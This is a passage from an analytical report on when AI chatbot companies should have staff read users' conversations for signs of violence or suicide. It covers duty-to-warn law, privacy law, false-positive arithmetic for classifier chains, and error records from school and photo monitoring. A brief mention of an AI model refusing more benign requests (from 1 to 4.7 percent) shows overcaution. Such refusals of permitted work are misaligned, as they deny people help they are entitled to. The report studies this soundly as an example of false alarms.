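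Another federal court reached a different result in the same month. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a judge in Michigan refused to make a self-represented plaintiff hand over material about her use of AI in the case, according to Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*. Christakis partly reconciles the rulings by separating two issues. Records held by a provider are not privileged, but courts have not settled whether litigants who use an AI tool lose the protection that their own case preparation would otherwise have. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call Rakoff's ruling flawed and worry that it threatens access to legal help through AI.

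Conversations that a company refers to law enforcement can also become evidence. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) describes a Florida case in which OpenAI contacted the FBI about a user who had repeatedly described plans to harm an ex-girlfriend. Local police found that he had also been sending her anonymous messages. He pleaded guilty in August and received eight years of probation. Police said the chat made the threats more credible, though the messages to her would have mattered without it.

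### Should companies have a duty to warn?

Therapists face a stricter rule than chatbot companies. Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his doctors that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who questioned him and let him go, and he later killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect an identifiable victim once they determine, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence. California therapists can now meet this duty by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

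*Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* (Lior, 2026) reports that 29 states impose a duty on therapists to warn or protect, 17 permit them to act but don't require it, and 4 recognise neither a duty nor a permission. Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, proposes a similar but narrow duty for AI companies, which courts would develop case by case. In a later article, Lior (2026) suggests that the duty should arise only when an AI system has flagged a user's behaviour and people have reviewed it. A court could then ask what the company knew and whether it did enough, without first deciding whether a chatbot is a defective product.

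The Tumbler Ridge account, which had been through both steps, would meet that trigger. Lior also discusses *Gavalas v. Google*, a wrongful death suit filed in March. The suit alleges that a man's Gemini account was flagged 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content before he killed himself, and that Google never restricted the account. In such a case there is no outside victim to warn, so Lior suggests that companies might ask even adults for an emergency contact.

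Others find the comparison with therapy partly persuasive. In UW Tech Policy Lab's *If chatbots are therapists, what are obligations?* (2026), the law professor Ryan Calo wonders whether a therapist's duty to warn would be appropriate when people use a chatbot in place of a therapist. But Lior recognises several difficulties. Even trained therapists predict violence poorly, and a company's moderators may have less expertise. Violent talk is common online, so there would be many false positives. Many users who write about violence never name a victim, which leaves it unclear to whom the company owes the duty. A company also holds the private conversations of millions of people, far more than any therapist treats, and a broad duty could push it into surveillance on the government's behalf.

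Lior argues that weaker confidentiality online makes a duty to warn easier to justify there than in therapy. This seems the least convincing part of the proposal. In therapy, the duty is an exception for extreme cases, and patients have strong confidentiality in all others, which chatbot users would lack. Legislators who want to extend the duty to chatbots should consider extending some of that confidentiality too.

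The SCA may also conflict with a duty to warn potential victims. Its emergency exception allows disclosure to the government but not to a private person. If the Act covers chatbots, a company that told a potential victim what a user had written could be breaking federal law, even though a therapist in California would be expected to give the same warning. A workable duty would probably have to require companies to alert the police instead, or Congress would have to change the exception.

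Lior's trigger would also let a company avoid the duty by making sure nobody reads any chats. Lior expects courts to reject such deliberate blindness. That should work against a company that dismisses its reviewers after a lawsuit, but it would be harder to apply to one that builds its product so that the company cannot read chats. Christakis reports that Meta launched a WhatsApp mode of this kind in May, and it has an obvious privacy justification. A duty to warn could also make users more guarded in what they type, which would reduce the number of warnings.

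Courts have not yet settled the matter. In The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026), Jennifer Granick, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union, predicts more litigation over companies' responsibility to report. Granick also says it is unclear whether Section 230, the federal law that generally shields internet companies from liability for what users post, protects them when users talk to a chatbot.

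### Crisis protocols and Canada's Bill C-34

Some legislators have regulated how the chatbot replies rather than when the company contacts the police. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which it defines broadly enough that some general-purpose chatbots may qualify. Operators must have a protocol to keep the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and must publish the protocol. From July 2027 they must also report each year how many referrals they made, without identifying users. New York's law is similar but defines companion chatbots more narrowly, according to Baker McKenzie (2026). Software can do everything these protocols require during the conversation. Neither law requires a company to have a person read the chat or to tell the police about it.

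Canada's Bill C-34, which the government introduced on June 10, 2026, would go further by covering violence against others. Section 51 of the text published by the Parliament of Canada would require emergency measures for crisis intervention. According to a guide from refdesk.ca (2026), the chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to crisis services when the user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to cause serious bodily harm. An immediate interruption would again have to come from software.

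The bill does not appear to compel reports to the police. McCarthy Tétrault, a Canadian law firm, says that operators would have to describe any protocols they have for escalating serious risks to law enforcement, and disclose how often they use them. These disclosures would answer some of the complaints about secrecy from Christakis and from Cheon and colleagues, without turning companies into agents of the state. The political dispute that followed Tumbler Ridge is partly about whether this requirement goes far enough.

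Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026) lists two other duties for chatbots. Companies would have to reduce the risk that their chatbots communicate harmful content and the risk that they behave harmfully, for instance by encouraging suicide or acts that could kill someone. A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the rules, with fines of up to 5 percent of a company's global revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater. The rules would apply only to services whose number of users exceeds a threshold the government has not yet set.

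The bill is not close to taking effect. *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (Geist, 2026) reported that the House of Commons heritage committee would hold at least 16 hours of hearings from mid-November. By December 5, the committee had one day of testimony left, with amendments to follow in the new year, according to *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026). The bill would then have to pass the House and the Senate. Most of the argument so far has been about its ban on social media accounts for under-16s and its definition of hate speech, not chatbots.

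Until then, Canadian companies work under the country's general privacy statute, PIPEDA. It lets an organisation disclose personal information without consent to someone who needs it because of an emergency that threatens a person's life, health or security. Unlike the SCA, it requires the organisation to inform the person whose information it disclosed, in writing and without delay. Cheon and colleagues recommend a similar notice after referral.

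### The European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats reading a chat as a use of personal data, and every use needs one of six legal bases. Consent is a poor basis for safety review, because people can withdraw it and a would-be attacker presumably would. Most companies will prefer the "legitimate interests" basis, which allows a use that is necessary for a genuine purpose unless the person's interests outweigh it. This test is closer to the moral conditions for reading a chat than anything in American law, because it depends on whether the company needed to read the chat and how much doing so harmed the user.

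Safety is a legitimate purpose, but gathering evidence for the police is more doubtful. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a commercial social network cannot in principle claim a legitimate interest in sharing data with the police to prevent and detect crime. It also held that protecting life is not a basis for processing everyone's data in a purely abstract and preventive way. Under the GDPR's preamble, however, reporting possible crimes or threats to public security in individual cases is a legitimate interest. The most plausible reading is that a company may report a threat it finds while keeping its service safe, but may not use the service to search for suspects.

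The rules on sensitive data are a bigger obstacle. The GDPR forbids the use of data about health, sex life, religion and several other matters unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interests are not among the exceptions. A user who writes about suicide discloses health data. The user's explicit consent would allow a reviewer to read it, but users cannot consent for the friends and relatives they describe. Another exception covers protecting someone's life, but only when the person the data describes cannot give consent, and another covers substantial public interests defined by law. In the *Meta* case, the court added that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, one sensitive item brings the whole set under the ban. Few long chats would escape that rule, so companies that review European users' conversations at scale probably have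 a weaker legal basis than their privacy notices suggest.

The GDPR also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone (Article 22). A referral to the police by software alone would very likely qualify, and closing an account might. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. By the same logic, a decision would still count as automated if a reviewer approved whatever the software recommended. European law therefore makes it hard for a company to let a person read a chat, but also hard to take serious action over a chat that no person has read.

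The Digital Services Act, an EU law on online services, comes closest to imposing a general duty to report. Under Article 18, a hosting service that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly inform the authorities. Unlike the American emergency exception, this is an obligation, and it covers crimes that are likely but have not yet happened. It binds chatbot companies only if they count as hosting services, which store information at a user's request. Storing chat histories fits that description fairly well, but generating replies does not. The Act also prohibits any general obligation to monitor users, so even if Article 18 applies, a company has to report only what it already knows.

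## Where should the alarm threshold be set, and how many harmless conversations will be read?

The laws in the last section do not specify how likely a threat must be before a person may read a chat, so companies decide that themselves when they choose their thresholds. Because attackers are so rare, reviewers will read many harmless conversations even with a fairly strict threshold.

### Why most flags are false

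Precision depends on the base rate (b), the recall (r) and the false-positive rate (f), which is the share of harmless conversations that the software wrongly flags. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, combines them:

precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator, b × r, is the share of all conversations that are dangerous and flagged. The denominator adds the share that are harmless but flagged.

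Suppose a service has 1.2 billion weekly users, about as many as ChatGPT. The rates here are invented, and for simplicity everything a user writes in a week counts as one conversation. One user in a million, or 1,200 people, is planning an attack. The software has a recall of 90 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent, so it flags 1,080 of the attackers and about 1.2 million harmless users. Its precision is about 0.09 percent, meaning roughly 1 flag in 1,100 is correct.

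Better recall would hardly help, because software that found all 1,200 attackers would still have a precision of only 0.1 percent. Cutting the false-positive rate by 90 percent would help much more, reducing the harmless flags to 120,000. The number of attackers barely affects how many harmless users the software flags. If only one user in 100 million were planning an attack, the software would flag about 11 attackers and the same 1.2 million harmless users.

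At five minutes per conversation, reading all of these would take about 2,500 full-time staff, so a company has good reason to run a slower, more careful filter over the flagged conversations before anyone reads them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for that family of models, describes such a design for biological and cyber threats. Fast classifiers flag conversations that touch on either subject, and a reasoning model then examines the flagged conversations.

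### Adding a second filter

Suppose the second filter in the invented example sends a human reader 90 percent of the attackers and 1 percent of the harmless users it checks. The reader then recognises 90 percent of the remaining attackers and wrongly suspects 5 percent of the remaining harmless users.

| Stage | Attackers remaining | Harmless users remaining | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,200 | 1.2 billion | 0.0001 percent |
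| After the first filter | 1,080 | 1.2 million | 0.09 percent |
| After the second filter | 972 | 12,000 | 7.5 percent |
| After the human reader | 875 | 600 | 59 percent |

Staff read every conversation that passes both filters, about 13,000 a week, and more than nine in ten are harmless. This requires about 27 full-time readers, which is manageable, but two in five of the people still under suspicion at the end have done nothing wrong, and 325 attackers remain undetected.

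A harmless user has, on average, about a 1 in 100,000 chance of having a conversation read in any given week, or roughly 1 in 2,000 over a year. That risk would be small if everyone shared it equally, but in practice it would fall mostly on people who often write about violence for innocent reasons, such as crime novelists, and reviewers could read the same person's conversations repeatedly.

This calculation holds only if the second filter wrongly passes 1 percent of the harmless conversations that the first filter flagged. A company that measures the rate on ordinary chats, most of which are about topics like recipes and homework, will get a figure that is much too low. If the second filter passes one in five of the first filter's false alarms, 240,000 harmless conversations will reach human readers each week instead of 12,000.

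Language models seem to share some mistakes. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) tested how they label online comments for toxicity. Every model flagged comments with four or more second-person words, such as "you", at least three times as often as comments with none, even though the reference labels marked both groups as harmless. One of the models, Claude Haiku, did not do this in chatbot dialogues, so this mistake may not carry over to safety review. But if two filters share a mistake like this, the second will remove few of the first one's errors.

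Developing the safeguards separately can reduce the problem. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, for biological threats, OpenAI trained the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that the two would be less likely to fail together.

Shared mistakes, however, reduce the number of missed attackers. If both filters and the reader all overlook the same 120 attackers, the chain misses 120 instead of 325. A company that adds a very different kind of filter to spare harmless users may therefore miss more dangerous ones.

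### How common are dangerous conversations?

The best public estimates are for suicide. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15 percent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It put possible signs of psychosis or mania at 0.07 percent. The estimates do not cover people planning to hurt others. OpenAI gave no new estimates in *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026), though it reported more than 900 million weekly users by then. If the 0.15 percent estimate still held, that would be about 1.35 million people a week.

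OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change such figures considerably. Suppose a tool finds every real case but also wrongly counts 0.1 percent of everyone else. If the true figure were 0.05 percent, the tool would report 0.15 percent unless someone corrected for the error.

Taken at face value, the suicide estimate is 1,500 times the invented rate for attacks. Among 1.2 billion users, the first filter from the example would correctly flag 1.6 million people at risk of suicide and wrongly flag 1.2 million others. Its precision would be 57 percent, compared with 0.09 percent for attacks. But reading all 2.8 million flagged conversations each week would take nearly 6,000 people. The main obstacle to human review for suicide is the number of people who really are in distress.

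For violence, the only public clue is OpenAI's figure of about 200 referrals in a quarter, or around 15 a week. The hypothetical chain would produce nearly 1,500 suspects a week, so either OpenAI refers a small fraction of the people its staff suspect, or far fewer than one user in a million reveals a planned attack to a chatbot. If the true rate is one in 100 million, the two filters would flag about 10 attackers a week for human readers, along with the same 12,000 harmless users.

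### How well do real detectors perform?

Very few published tests use real conversations. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) used conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs most of the research team. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations without knowing which ones a language model had flagged for suicide or self-harm, and found 6 that involved either. The model had flagged all 6, along with 5 harmless ones, for a precision of 55 percent.

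This is a good result, but it depends on a base rate of 1 percent, which one might expect on an app for people with mental-health problems. The judge wrongly flagged 0.8 percent of harmless conversations. At that rate, a service with 1.2 billion users would have 10 million false flags a week. The false-flag rate might well be lower on a general chatbot, where fewer people discuss their feelings. The recall of 100 percent is also uncertain, because it is based on only 6 cases and the true figure could plausibly be as low as 54 percent.

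Stamatis and colleagues also raised the threshold partway through the study, which reduced the number of conversations people read. The judge assessed each conversation four times. In a September sample of 10,000, a single flag was enough. After setting aside the conversations that Ash's own safety classifier had already caught, the team sent 276 to clinicians, who found that 231 were harmless. In a December sample of the same size, a conversation needed at least three flags. Clinicians then read 68, of which 33 were harmless.

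The September sample suggests that the stricter threshold would have missed few people who needed help. In the 318 conversations that the judge flagged only once or twice, the team found no at-risk user who had gone without crisis resources. However, the clinicians were checking whether Ash had responded properly, and a company looking for attackers could not assume that its software had already dealt with them.

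Repeating this study for attacks would also be hard. The clinicians had to read 600 conversations to find 6 cases. At one attacker per million users, a company would have to read about 6 million conversations to find as many, and nearly all of them would be harmless. Measuring an attack detector's recall on a random sample would therefore invade a great deal of privacy, so companies test on collections of difficult examples instead.

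The GPT-5.6 System Card reports that on one such collection, OpenAI's two-stage monitor caught 94.8 percent of the biological cases and 80.6 percent of the cyber ones. The card does not give a false-positive rate alongside these figures, so readers cannot calculate the precision. The GPT-6 Astra card describes the same two-stage design but includes an outside test that measured both kinds of error. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9 percent of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals of benign requests rose from 1 percent to 4.7 percent. The test measured refused requests, not flagged users, but it shows how quickly false alarms can grow as a system becomes more cautious.

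Models with the same accuracy score can have very different false-positive rates. *OrgForge-IT* (2026) tested how well language models find malicious employees in a simulated company. Two models had the same main score of 0.80, but one had a false-positive rate of 2.1 percent and escalated 3 people, while the other had a rate of 81.3 percent and escalated 41.

The closest published match to the two filters in the example is a system from Sword Health, a digital health company, described in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (Areias, Botelho and colleagues, 2026). A small classifier checks each new message along with the conversation so far. When it flags a message, a reasoning model checks whether the risk is real or the user is exaggerating, speaking in metaphor or describing something in the past. The team tested the system on conversations between AI models and simulated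 patients, whose profiles came from real accounts of mental-health problems. Five psychologists labelled the results.

The system caught 92 percent of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flagged 15 percent of the safe ones. Its precision was also 92 percent, but only because most of the test conversations were dangerous. The safe conversations were difficult ones, so they reasonably represent the safe conversations that a first filter would pass on to a second. If the second filter in the example had a false-positive rate of 15 percent instead of the invented 1 percent, it would send readers 180,000 harmless conversations a week.

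Threats to other people were harder to identify than self-harm. When one psychologist's judgment was enough to count a conversation as dangerous, 84 percent of the system's flags for harm to others were correct, but only 55 percent were when a majority had to agree. The figure for self-harm hardly changed. The system's measured accuracy therefore depends partly on whose judgment of danger the team accepts.

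### How likely must the danger be?

To choose a threshold, a company has to weigh what reading achieves against what it costs. Let p be the probability that a particular conversation is dangerous, given everything the software has found. Reading it brings a benefit B if it is dangerous and does harm H if it is not. Either way the company pays a handling cost k for the reviewer's time and for keeping the material secure. Reading is worthwhile on average when

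p × B − (1 − p) × H − k > 0

Rearranging this gives p × (B + H) > H + k, and therefore

p > (H + k) ÷ (B + H)

B is smaller than the value of the lives at stake because a review saves those lives only if the reader recognises the danger and somebody then prevents it. The review of the Tumbler Ridge account, for example, did not prevent the attack.

The table shows how the threshold changes with the type of danger. The values are invented, and one unit is the harm of reading an ordinary harmless conversation.

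| Concern | B | H | k | Read if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass violence | 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Self-harm | 200 | 3 | 1 | 1 in 50 |
| Spam | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | 4 in 5 |

Mass violence has the lowest threshold because a successful reading could save many people. Self-harm also threatens life, but a human reader adds less because the chatbot can offer a helpline immediately. The user also loses privacy even when the risk is real, which lowers B further, and H is higher because these conversations tend to be more intimate. Reading spam gains so little that a person should do it only when the estimated probability is already fairly high, and at that point the software might as well act alone. If B falls below k, no probability is high enough to justify reading.

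Companies should apply the rule only after running every automated check that is easy to run. In the earlier example, about 1 in 1,100 users flagged by the first filter is an attacker. That is well above the threshold of 1 in 5,000 for mass violence, so a company that applied the rule at this stage would conclude that it should read all 1.2 million conversations. The second filter separates out 13,000 conversations with a 7.5 percent chance of danger. The remaining conversations, nearly 1.2 million, have a chance of about 1 in 11,000, which is below the threshold.

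The same reasoning applies to actions other than reading. Anthropic runs a classifier on Claude that flags possible suicidal thoughts, as well as fiction centred on suicide or self-harm, and shows the user a banner with helpline details. A novelist who is wrongly shown the banner loses almost nothing, so a very low threshold makes sense. That threshold would be too low for deciding which conversations a person reads.

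The formula also requires p to be a real probability, but a classifier's score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean that 80 percent of conversations with that score are dangerous. The company can check by measuring what share of the reviewed conversations at each score are dangerous, although reviewers will make mistakes.

### Two objections to the rule

Some people will reject any trade of one person's privacy against another's safety. On a rights-based view, a harmless user has a claim against having their conversations read, and no benefit to strangers cancels it. The formula does not account for this claim. Someone who values ten lives at $100 million, and puts the harm and the handling cost of a reading at $5 each, would set B at 20 million. The threshold would then be 1 in 10 million, and even users whom the software had never flagged would pass it, so the rule would favour reading everyone's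 conversations.

B is arguably much too high here, because it assumes that reading always stops the attack. If reading stopped only one attack in a hundred, the threshold would rise to 1 in 100,000. Reviewers would then leave unflagged users' conversations unread, but they would still open the 1.2 million conversations that the second filter had discarded. It seems wrong for so many people's privacy to depend on a guess about how often the police arrive in time.

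A strict rights-based view also has a problem: if a company may never read a harmless conversation, it may not read any, because no filter is perfect. A compromise is to let staff read a conversation only if the probability that it is dangerous meets a fixed minimum, however large B is. At a minimum of 5 percent, staff would read at most 19 harmless conversations, on average, for each dangerous one. The exact figure is a matter of judgment, but some minimum seems right, partly because B is the hardest number to estimate and a company will be tempted to raise it after every widely reported attack. In the example, the average conversation that passes both filters would meet the 5 percent minimum. If attackers are really one in 100 million, the average would fall far short, and the company would need better filters before letting staff read any conversations.

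Another objection is that the formula counts only the harm done when someone reads a conversation. Having the policy also does harm, because users who know that a stranger might read their chats may avoid discussing an illness or an abusive partner, even if nobody ever reads them.

This harm could outweigh the benefit of human review. With the values in the table for mass violence, reading the 13,000 conversations brings a net benefit of about 9.7 million units a week. If the policy made each of 1.2 billion users worse off by one hundredth of a unit, the total loss would be 12 million. The policy would then do more harm than good, even though every reading passed the test. The formula also leaves out the possibility that the policy would discourage some attackers from using the chatbot to plan. So a company needs to decide separately whether to have human review at all and, if so, which conversations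 to read. A higher threshold strengthens the case for having review only if users know about it and believe the company keeps to it.

### When the signs are spread over many chats

So far, everything a user writes in a week has counted as one conversation. Real detectors often assess one message at a time, but in the hardest self-harm and violence tests in the GPT-6 Astra System Card, usually no single message reveals what the user intends.

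Bayes' rule shows how weak signs can add up. Suppose an attacker is three times as likely as a harmless user to send a certain kind of message, such as a question about a former employer's working hours. One such message raises the probability of an attack from 1 in a million to 3 in a million, which is too low to trigger an alarm at any sensible threshold. Ten different signs of the same strength, if they were independent, would multiply the odds by about 59,000 and raise the probability to nearly 6 percent.

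The signs are rarely independent, though. A novelist working on a revenge story might send all ten messages for the same innocent reason, and those after the first few would add little evidence about whether the danger was real. Software that multiplied the odds for all ten would greatly overestimate the probability that the novelist was dangerous.

Judging each message separately and flagging the user if any one crosses the threshold still misses the attacker whose messages are all mild, and it gives harmless users many more chances to trigger an alarm. With a false-positive rate of 0.1 percent per message, someone who sends 100 messages a week has nearly a 10 percent chance of at least one false flag each week.

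Areias and colleagues found a similar difference between messages and conversations. Their system caught 57 percent of the individual messages that the psychologists considered dangerous, but 92 percent of the dangerous conversations. It wrongly flagged 4 percent of safe messages and 15 percent of safe conversations. Some of the missed messages reflect disagreement about when a conversation became dangerous, since the system often flagged it a little later than the psychologists did. Accuracy on individual messages is therefore a poor guide to how many users a company will flag.

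Even a system that reads whole conversations can miss context from earlier ones. Stamatis and colleagues describe a user of Ash who invented a code in which shapes and symbols stood for self-harm and colours for how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in the code, the safety classifier did not flag the messages, which would have been meaningless to anyone who had not seen the explanation.

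OpenAI's safety summaries are short notes that carry a serious concern from one chat to the next. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's rate of safe responses in difficult tests spanning several conversations improved by 52 percent for harm to others and by 39 percent for suicide and self-harm. These tests measured how the chatbot replied, not how many harmless users a company would flag if it used the summaries to choose conversations for review. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which is good, but a false note could still make a user's later, innocent messages look more concerning.

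Linking chats also makes each review more intrusive. To judge a pattern across ten conversations, a reviewer may have to open all ten. If that does ten times the harm and takes ten times as long, the table's threshold for mass violence rises from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 500.

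## How often are alarms and reviewers wrong in practice?

The calculations in the last section used invented error rates for the software and the human reader. AI companies have not published the real ones. But for years, software and reviewers have searched students' files, family photographs and social media posts for signs of danger, and their mistakes give some idea of what to expect with AI chats.

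### School monitoring

Thousands of American school districts scan what students write on school accounts and devices. One vendor, Gaggle, covers about 6 million students. *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025) describes how Gaggle's algorithm looks for signs of suicide, self-harm, bullying or violence and sends a screenshot to the company's reviewers. If the reviewers think the problem may be serious, the company alerts the school.

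A human reviewer has normally read an alert before it reaches a school, but many alerts are still wrong. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reports an Associated Press analysis of more than 1,200 incidents that Gaggle sent to the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, over ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be nonissues, including over 200 false alarms from homework. The software and reviewers together therefore had a precision of a little over one third.

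The officials also say that the software detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. Even 60 such threats would be only 1 in 20 alerts. A school might reasonably accept that ratio if a false alarm leads to nothing more than a short talk with a counsellor. We can't calculate recall from the Lawrence figures, because nobody counted the students in danger whom Gaggle missed.

The false alarms probably affect some students more than others. In Vancouver, Washington, about 1 in 10 students had an alert about them within a year, compared with about 1 in 4 at the district's arts school. Staff there called one student to the principal's office over a short story with a mildly violent scene.

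Some mistakes do far more harm than an awkward conversation. In Tennessee, a 13-year-old girl whose friends had been teasing her about her tan replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans. Gaggle flagged it, and police arrested her the same morning. Her mother says officers strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. Gaggle's chief executive said the school should have treated the joke as a teachable moment, but a state law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations. The county's figures do not show how many of those children were in danger.

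In both school monitoring and safety review of AI chats, software and then a stranger examine private writing that is rarely dangerous. The main difference is that a school counsellor can ask the student what the words meant, often on the same day, which resolves many false alarms. A reviewer at a chatbot company does not ask the user, but a whole chat usually gives the reviewer more context than a screenshot would.

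### Photo scanning

Child sexual abuse material is easier for software to detect than threats are, because possessing the image is itself the crime and nobody has to predict what its owner will do. Even so, Google and its reviewers got at least two cases badly wrong.

The New York Times' *A Dad Took Photos of His Naked Toddler for the Doctor* (2022) describes the case of Mark, a father in San Francisco who photographed his toddler's swollen groin because a nurse asked for pictures before a video appointment. Google's software flagged the pictures, and the company disabled his account and reported him. Google's human reviewers should have prevented this, but they also missed the innocent explanation. The company later told the newspaper that they had not seen a rash or redness in the photograph.

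Google employees then looked through all of Mark's family photographs, according to EFF, a digital rights group. San Francisco police found that he had committed no crime, and Houston police cleared a second father whom Google had reported. Google still refused to restore Mark's account after he sent it the police findings. Further human review offers little protection if the reviewers assume the first decision was right.

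Two known mistakes are not enough to calculate an error rate, because most people in Mark's position would have little reason to contact a newspaper. IAPP's *Google child abuse image detecting tool reports parents sending medical photos* (2022) says that Google had filed more than 600,000 reports in the previous year and disabled more than 270,000 accounts.

Police statistics cover many more cases but are easy to misread. German federal police received 205,728 tips in 2024 from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). Of these, 106,353 were relevant under German criminal law, according to a joint release by the interior ministry, the federal police and the government's commissioner on child abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). The other 48 percent were not all false positives, since an image can be illegal in the United States but not in Germany. In the end, the police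 passed on about 16,000 cases to state authorities, according to heise online's *Sexual abuse*. The German detectives' union, BDK, still says a considerable share of investigations into such images begin with these tips.

A correct report can also be useless to the police. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, a 2024 study based on interviews with 66 people in industry, law enforcement and civil society, found that officers struggle to decide which reports to investigate first. Two reports may each describe a user who uploaded a single illegal image, with nothing in either to show that one will lead nowhere and the other will uncover a child whom the uploader is still abusing.

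Many companies also leave basic details out of their reports. NCMEC's *Briefly* classed about half of all reports in 2023 as "informational", meaning they had no apparent link to child exploitation, gave too little information to identify a jurisdiction, or contained viral material that people had shared as a joke or in outrage. The share fell to 22 percent in 2024, mostly because NCMEC and Meta began to bundle reports of the same viral material. Without bundling, it would have been about 46 percent. Techdirt cites estimates that between 5 and 7.6 percent of American reports lead to an arrest.

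Chatbot companies make far fewer referrals over violence, so for now they are unlikely to overwhelm the police in the same way. A broad legal duty to report threats could change that. It would also produce reports that are harder to check, because an officer can compare an image with a legal definition, but whether a message is a threat may depend on what the writer meant.

### Suicide detection on Facebook

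In 2017, Facebook began using software to look for signs of suicide in posts and live videos. Trained reviewers examined what it flagged and could ask local emergency services to check on the user. In November 2018, Mark Zuckerberg said this had helped first responders reach about 3,500 people in a year.

That figure counts everyone reached, whether or not they were in danger. As Natasha Singer reported in *In Screening for Suicide Risk, Facebook Takes On Tricky Public Health Role* (The New York Times, 2018), Facebook did not track the outcomes of its calls to the police, citing privacy. Singer found both successes and failures. Facebook helped police in South Carolina find a man who was attempting suicide on a live video. In Ohio, a woman told a visiting officer that she was not suicidal, but the officer said she had to go to hospital for an assessment, either voluntarily or in custody.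 Nobody outside Facebook can say whether successes or failures were more common, and Facebook may not know either.

Facebook's task was similar to a chatbot company's, since both have to judge from someone's writing whether that person is about to die. But Facebook's software could also use comments from friends, such as "Are you OK?", as evidence that a post was serious, and friends could report the post themselves. A chatbot company has no such comments or reports, but its model can ask the user a follow-up question, and the answer may be more useful than a friend's guess.

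### How well trained assessors predict harm

Research on clinicians gives reason to doubt how much better people are than software at understanding intentions, which is the advantage usually cited for human review. Woodford and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy of Clinician Predictions of Future Self-Harm*, combined eight studies of 22,499 patients whom clinicians had assessed without a formal scale. The clinicians had given a high-risk rating to only 31 percent of the patients who later harmed themselves and to 15 percent of those who did not.

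Predictions of suicide are also often wrong. Large and colleagues (2016) combined 37 studies of psychiatric patients and found that about 95 percent of patients classed as high-risk did not die by suicide, while nearly half of the suicides occurred in the lower-risk groups. A reviewer who dismisses a case as low risk should therefore not assume the user is safe.

Fazel and colleagues (2012) analysed formal risk assessment instruments in 73 samples with 24,827 people, many of them offenders or psychiatric patients. The instruments designed to predict violence flagged 92 percent of the people who went on to be violent, but also 64 percent of those who did not. Of the people flagged, 41 percent went on to be violent, a share that was this high partly because roughly one in four people assessed did so.

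In the last section's example, software passed 972 attackers and 12,000 harmless users to human readers each week. The table shows what would happen if those readers had the error rates from the research.

| Reader performs like | Attackers recognised | Harmless users suspected | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented reader | 875 | 600 | 59 percent |
| Clinicians predicting self-harm | 301 | 1,800 | 14 percent |
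| Instruments predicting violence | 894 | 7,680 | 10 percent |

The comparison is unfair to reviewers in some respects. The clinicians and instruments were predicting behaviour months or years ahead, while a reviewer mainly has to decide whether there is a plan now. Some patients whom clinicians rated as high risk may also have avoided self-harm because they received better care. But the clinicians had met their patients and could usually consult their records. A reviewer may well do better than the clinicians when a user has written out a detailed plan, but there is little reason to expect this when the user has said only that they are furious with a former boss.

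### What structured threat assessment needs

Structured assessment is meant to reduce such errors by having the assessor consider the same factors in every case. The HCR-20, a widely used guide to assessing the risk of violence, lists 20 factors. Ten concern the person's history, such as earlier violence; five concern their recent mental state and behaviour; and five concern their future circumstances, such as where they will live and who will support them. The assessor decides which factors are present and relevant, considers how violence might come about, and then makes an overall judgment instead of deriving the result automatically from a score.

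The psychologist Dewey Cornell and colleagues at the University of Virginia developed a version for schools. It distinguishes between making a threat and posing one. A team interviews the student and any witnesses and records the exact words of the threat. It then decides whether the threat was transient, such as a joke or a moment of anger, or substantive, meaning the student still intends to hurt someone. Transient threats can end with an explanation or an apology. For the most serious substantive threats, the team involves the police, arranges a mental health evaluation and writes a safety plan.

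In a trial in 35 schools, teams assessed 188 threats and resolved about 70 percent as transient. Follow-up interviews with the schools found no sign that students had carried out any of the threats. The trial had no comparison group, so it cannot show how many attacks the teams prevented, but it suggests that people who can ask questions can dismiss most threats without serious harm.

A chatbot company can copy the checklist, and OpenAI already rates serious cases against structured criteria, but a company cannot easily interview the user. Without an interview, a reviewer using the HCR-20 would have to leave most of the historical factors blank unless the user happened to mention them, and take the user's word for the rest. Filling in the blanks would mean reading more of the user's past chats or investigating the user's life, and either would make the review much more intrusive.

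### Jokes, diaries, fiction and plans

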